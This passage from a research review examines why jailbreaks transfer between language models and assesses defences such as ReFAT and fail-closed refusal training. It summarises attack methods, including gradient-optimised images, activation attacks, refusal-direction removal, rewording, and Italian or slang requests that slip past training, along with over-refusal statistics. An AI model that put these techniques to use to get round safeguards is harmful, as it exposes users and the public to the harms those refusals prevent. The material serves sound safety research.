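Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, and that gaps in safety training don't fully explain them. Their evidence fits poorly with the brittle-features view of refusals, which predicts that jailbreaks transfer mainly between models that have learned the same cues from similar safety data. In the imitation experiment, transfer increased even though the models copied only answers to harmless requests and were trained on their own refusals.

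This is consistent with the view if the cues depend partly on what a model learned before safety training. Two models that represent crime in similar ways may learn to refuse in response to similar cues, even if their safety data differ. Developers also often train models in the same family on much of the same data, so similarity on harmless prompts may partly reflect similar safety training.

Differences between the 33 kinds of jailbreak may also affect the prediction score. Some kinds may work on almost every model and others on almost none. A jailbreak's strength on one model would then predict its success on another even if the two models shared no particular weakness. Comparing jailbreaks only with others of the same kind would remove this effect.

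Even perfect transfer would show only that two models fail on the same inputs. It would not show that the attack had changed a pattern that helps with ordinary requests. Without a relabelling experiment on refusals, the results fit shared brittle features and shared flaws in how the models represent inputs about equally well.

### Images that jailbreak only one model

Adversarial images that fool one classifier often fool others, so researchers expected images that jailbreak one chat model to work on others too. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, using more than 40 open models that accept text and images. They used gradients to adjust an image until it made harmful answers to many requests more likely.

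An image made to jailbreak one model always worked on that model but had almost no effect on any other, even when the two shared the component that processes images or the language model that writes the answer. The researchers also made images to attack eight models at once. In all three groups they tried, the image worked on every model in the group but on none outside it.

They then looked for transfer between closely related models, where it should be easiest. Among four models that had started out identical and had overlapping training data, an image made for one raised the score for harmful, helpful answers on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score was about 87.5% on the model the image was made for. Images also transferred partially between versions of one model saved at different points in training, but less well the longer the later version had trained. The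 images did not transfer between two models that started out identical and differed only in whether developers had trained them in one stage or two.

Schaeffer and colleagues report that they made serious efforts to find transferable image jailbreaks and largely failed, though they don't claim that such jailbreaks are impossible. Their results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the vision account. If the jailbreak images exploited brittle visual features, models with the same image component should have shared the weakness.

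The attacks also took about as long whether or not the language model had been through safety training. If the images worked by reversing the cues behind refusals, models that rarely refuse should have been easier to attack. The images may instead force particular outputs in a way that has little to do with refusal. In that case, their failure to transfer is weak evidence about the features that refusals rest on.

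### Attacks on inputs and attacks on activations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer to other models, while attacks on its activations usually can't, because each model arranges its activations differently. They propose this as the reason text jailbreaks transfer and image jailbreaks do not, and they tested it in four settings.

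The first is mathematical. Suppose one network represents an input as (3, 1) and outputs the first number. Another network swaps the two numbers, representing the input as (1, 3), and outputs the second. Both output 3, and they agree on every other input too, so any change to the input affects their outputs equally. But adding (−3, 0) to the activations lowers the first network's output to 0 and leaves the second's at 3, because the second network doesn't use the number that changed.

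Gupta and colleagues proved that when two networks differ by a random rotation in H dimensions, an activation attack made for one is equally likely to help or hurt when applied to the other. Its effect on the second network is typically about 1/√H as large as on the first, or 1/64 in a model with 4,096 dimensions.

The second setting used ten image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random initializations. Pixel changes worked almost as well on the other classifiers as on the ones they were made for. Activation changes worked just as well on the classifiers they were made for but mostly failed on the others. Those made at the first layer occasionally transferred, perhaps because the classifiers differed less there.

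In the third setting, the researchers attacked chat models with 80 adjustable lists of numbers, which they fed in where token activations would normally go. These attacks worked to varying degrees on the models they were made for, but almost never on independently developed ones. They transferred consistently between 13 versions of one Llama model that the researchers fine-tuned on different data or for different lengths of time. The activations of any two of these versions had an average similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

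The fourth setting again used models that accept images. Gupta and colleagues used a gradient search to make text jailbreaks for two models at a time, then tried them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the models shared a language model. They suggest that image attacks behave more like activation attacks because each model has its own component for converting image features into numbers that the language model can use. When they attacked those numbers directly, the attacks did transfer.

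This explains the failure of image jailbreaks well, but the success of text ones less well. The mathematical setting assumes that both networks respond identically to every input, so it doesn't explain why separately trained chat models would respond alike to a strange piece of text. Shared brittle features are one possible reason. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, and that their attacks on chat models gave very different results from one run to the next.

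Their findings are compatible with those of Angell and colleagues, whose measure of similarity depends only on which prompts lie close together, so rotating a model's activations would not change it. A text jailbreak passes through each model's own early layers, so it may be enough for two models to group prompts in similar ways for the jailbreak to transfer. An attack applied directly to the activations transfers only if the directions themselves match.

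### What a decade of vision defences achieved

The vision account also predicts that training on worst-case inputs will help. This adversarial training did help image classifiers, but in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini estimates that researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years and made very limited progress. By the time of the talk, the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 had levelled off. It had appeared to be rising steadily when researchers introduced a standard attack in 2020 and applied it to earlier defences, and it would have reached around 90% by the time of the talk if that trend had continued.

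Many published defences did not work at all. Carlini describes one from a leading security conference whose classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary pictures. In the paper's own evaluation, accuracy rose to nearly 100% under attack, a warning sign because an attack should lower accuracy. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell to 5%.

These mistakes happened on a problem that is relatively easy to test. An image classifier has a clear goal, and an attacker can use the same gradient methods that train it. Carlini says he can tell within two days whether an image defence works, but he doesn't think anyone can do this for a language model, where harm has no exact definition and an attacker has no smooth gradient to follow. He accepts that text might be easier to defend, since it offers an attacker far fewer possible inputs than an image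 does, but he worries that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence had succeeded.

A low attack success rate for a chat model is therefore weaker evidence than the same figure for an image classifier.

### Training without the refusal direction

Adversarial training on text takes a lot of computation because developers have to search for new attacks as the model changes. Yu and colleagues found that many jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction. Instead of searching for attacks, their method, ReFAT, removes that direction from the model's activations during training, so the model has to learn another way to recognise requests it should refuse.

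The training works as follows.

1. Every four training steps, the method samples 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and recalculates the refusal direction at each layer, since the direction moves as the model learns.
2. When the model processes a harmful request, the method removes the direction from every layer with probability p, and trains the model to refuse anyway.
3. The rest of the time, the model learns to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones with its activations intact.

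The loss combines these cases:

loss = p × (loss on refusals with the direction removed) + (1 − p) × (loss on refusals without removal) + (loss on helpful answers)

The method removes nothing when people use the finished model. It needs about 1.5 times as many forward passes as ordinary fine-tuning, while a method that searches for attack text during training needs more than 2,500 times as many.

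The table compares the original models to versions trained on the same data, either with or without the removal step. The three middle columns show attack success rates. The knowledge test is MMLU, a standard set of exam-style questions.

| Model and training | Meaningless text | Repeated rewording | Refusal direction removed | Over-refusal | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 2.8% | 65.9% |
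| Llama 3 8B, plain refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 3.6% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 2.4% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 63.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% | 7.6% | 58.9% |
| Mistral 7B, plain refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 70.0% | 11.6% | 58.2% |
| Mistral 7B, ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% | 11.6% | 58.2% |
| Gemma 7B, original | 61.4% | 38.4% | 92.8% | 10.8% | 52.0% |
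| Gemma 7B, plain refusal training | 54.7% | 29.5% | 44.2% | 11.6% | 52.4% |
| Gemma 7B, ReFAT | 11.6% | 8.8% | 18.8% | 11.3% | 52.4% |

Training on more examples of refusal helped little against meaningless text, so most of that improvement came from removing the direction. Knowledge scores fell by less than a point, if at all, whereas adversarial training had lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.5 points. Over-refusal rose noticeably only in Mistral, where plain refusal training raised it just as much. However, the training data included 150 requests from XSTest, the test set used to measure over-refusal, so over-refusal on other kinds of request could be higher.

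The trained Llama also refused differently. In examples where Yu and colleagues removed the direction, both models opened in much the same friendly tone, but the original went on to give harmful help while the trained model declined. The trained model had evidently learned something about refusing that did not depend on the first few words of its response.

Some attacks still worked, often by getting the model to answer in Italian or slang. The harmless requests used to calculate the refusal direction were in ordinary English, and Yu and colleagues suggest using more varied ones.

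It is less clear that ReFAT does for language models what adversarial training does for image classifiers. ReFAT uses the refusal direction instead of searching for the most damaging disturbance of the activations. Yu and colleagues justified this by comparing the refusal direction with 99 random disturbances. Refusal directions taken from the last few layers were close to the most damaging. But most random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have very little effect, so a proper search might find a much more damaging one.

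ReFAT also removes a signal inside the model instead of changing the request, so a model trained with it could still rely on the same surface cues to refuse. ReFAT's success is good evidence that refusals depended too heavily on one internal signal, but weaker evidence that the cues that trigger that signal were brittle.

### Several independent routes to refusal

Engineers call a safety mechanism fail-closed if a partial failure leaves it in its safe state, like a door that stays locked when the power goes out. Coalson and Hong (2026) argue in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that refusals in current models are fail-open, because suppressing one direction is often enough to make the model answer.

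In the earlier example of a model that refused when three signals added up to more than 10, losing any one signal stopped the refusal. If each signal were 12, the model would still refuse after losing two.

To build this kind of redundancy, Coalson and Hong train a model in up to ten rounds. Each round begins with a gradient search for a direction that controls refusal in the model as it now is. They then remove that direction, along with all those found in earlier rounds, from every layer and token:

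h′ = h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular directions that together span everything found so far. With these directions removed, the model learns to refuse 5,000 harmful requests, so it has to develop a new way of refusing. A second term in the loss keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

The table gives average success rates for six kinds of attack, over-refusal on 50 requests from XSTest, and average accuracy on six tests of general ability.

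| Model | Attack success before | After | Over-refusal before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 28% | 54% | 58.5% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 8% | 61.2% | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 2% | 12% | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 0% | 24% | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 6% | 4% | 68.4% | 68.0% |

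After training, attacks succeeded much less often on all five models. Three of the six attacks were optimised against the trained models themselves, which makes the result more convincing than a test with only old attacks would be. An attack that scrambles the request still worked on Gemma 2 9B 21.5% of the time, down from 82.0%.

General ability hardly changed, but over-refusal rose in four of the five models, and the average rate rose from 7.6% to 20.4%. In vision, researchers saw robust training reduce accuracy, while the main drawback here is that models refuse more harmless requests that sound dangerous. Refusals of ordinary instructions rose by less than two percentage points in every model.

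This drop in usefulness may be partly avoidable. When Coalson and Hong trained only a small set of added weights in Gemma 2 9B, the share of harmless requests it answered rose from 86.1% to 94.4%, with about the same resistance to attack. In Gemma 2 2B, they changed how strongly the training loss protected harmless answers, from no protection to the strongest setting. This raised the share answered from 40.8% to 94.5%, while attack success rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. The conflict between safety and usefulness in Chen and colleagues' theory concerns perfect safety, so it doesn't rule out gaining this much usefulness for a small loss of safety.

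To check for redundancy, Coalson and Hong removed the directions from the trained Llama 3 one after another. With all ten removed, the model gave harmful answers only 1% of the time, compared with 97% for a version trained by removing only the newest direction in each round. Since the method trains the model to refuse under nearly the same conditions, this test partly measures what the model was trained to do. Jailbreaks provide a more independent check. They weakened the first five directions by between 10% and 58%, but never suppressed all of them at once. The last five were barely active on any request, so the model may have fewer than ten working routes to refusal, or some that a single direction can't capture.

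Models may not need separate routes to resist attacks well. Another method, which trains the model to withstand harmful disturbances to its activations, allowed 2.1% of attacks to succeed across the five models, compared with 1.6% for the fail-closed method. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but the other method caused more over-refusal, at 39% on average. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it has no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its results.

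Routes that are independent inside the model may still depend on the same words in the request, so one rewording could defeat them all. Repeated rewording succeeded at most 4.0% of the time on any model, which suggests that this did not happen often. The training method in *HARC*, which strengthens both harm and refusal signals, also worked well against rewording but much less well against requests disguised as code.

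### What developers report about their newest models

Since many products also have guard models, only tests with those switched off bear on whether refusals themselves are brittle.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of whether the model's robustness extends beyond the attacks it was trained on. One uses a fixed set of jailbreaks that automated attackers wrote to break earlier GPT models. Half of them came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Another uses attackers that converse with the model and adapt to its replies, and these too were quite different from the ones used in training. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models on both tests, which suggests that its robustness does extend to new attacks.

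OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests involving cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests like these can exaggerate progress, since jailbreaks written to defeat older models will work better on those models. According to the system card, GPT-6 Astra is also less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests, so the gain does not seem to come from the model being stricter overall.

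OpenAI describes its training against prompt injection as adversarial training, in which an automated agent looks for attacks. In its own tests, resistance to instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The security firm Gray Swan estimated that attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0%, with up to 15 attempts allowed per scenario, though the version it tested had its safeguards on. Even a model with a 99% chance of resisting each independent attempt has only a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row.

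An outside test of a later model shows why a model and its guard models need separate tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests about evading biological screening when its guard models were off, although GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests under the same conditions. With the full safeguards on, every version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused them, so an ordinary user would not have noticed the difference. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test even with the guard models off.

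Anthropic's releases separate the layers in another way. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that the two are the same model, but Fable has added guard models. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but that result applies to the model and its guards together. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Anthropic judged the previous generation's cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult, but not impossible, to break.

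We can therefore learn little about refusals from some of the strongest protection. Angell and colleagues recommend separate guard models because developers can test and replace them without retraining the chat model. But guard models can also rely on brittle cues. For example, some classified answers as safe because they contained a refusal.

GPT-6 Astra's gains look better than the levelling-off that Carlini described, but Astra faced a much easier test. On CIFAR-10, the attacker has full access to the classifier and can follow its gradient for every picture, whereas OpenAI's adaptive attackers can only talk to the model. Astra's results are good evidence of progress against realistic attackers, but they don't show that refusals would survive the kind of attack that image defences face.

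### Results that would favour each view

To test whether brittle features explain transfer, researchers could train two different base models on the same safety data, and two copies of one base model on different safety data. If refusals rest on cues from the safety data, jailbreaks should transfer better between the models that share those data. The imitation experiment by Angell and colleagues counts somewhat against this prediction. If refusals rest on such cues, robust training should also make models somewhat less accurate where the old cues had helped. The over-refusal that Coalson and Hong found is not clearly an example of this, because their training did not target any particular cue.

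If safety training mainly changes the start of an answer, teaching a model to recover from harmful openings should give much of the protection that more elaborate methods do. Coalson and Hong compared this kind of training with other methods. On Llama 3, it reduced average attack success from 10.9% to 2.2%, but over-refusal rose from 2% to 74%, so the model may simply have become much stricter. On Gemma 2 9B, attacks still succeeded 39.6% of the time after the training. A fairer test would compare the methods' resistance to attacks at equal rates of over-refusal. If safety training does mainly change the start of an answer, jailbreaks should also transfer best between models that begin their refusals in similar ways, but none of these studies measured this.

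On the superposition view, models should share jailbreaks when the same features overlap in both. Rotating a model's activations leaves the overlaps between its features unchanged, so two models could have the same interference while using different directions. Gupta and colleagues' finding that activation attacks rarely transfer is therefore compatible with this view. To test it, researchers could train several models on identical data from different random starts and check whether models with similar overlaps share more jailbreaks. They could also measure overlap before and after ReFAT or fail-closed training. If resistance improved without any change in overlap, superposition would be a less likely explanation.

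If jailbreaks are a different kind of failure, role-play and persuasion should transfer widely, even between models that represent text differently, because they exploit aims that most chat models share. Meaningless text contains no reason to answer, so its transfer should depend much more on how similarly the models represent text. Angell and colleagues combined all 33 kinds of jailbreak. Analysing each kind separately would test this directly, starting with the dissimilar models that still shared jailbreaks. Attacks in Italian and slang got past ReFAT, which suggests gaps in what safety training covered. If adding such requests to the training data stopped these attacks and also protected the model in languages that were not added, the model would have learned a more general rule. If each language needed its own examples, that would favour mismatched generalisation.
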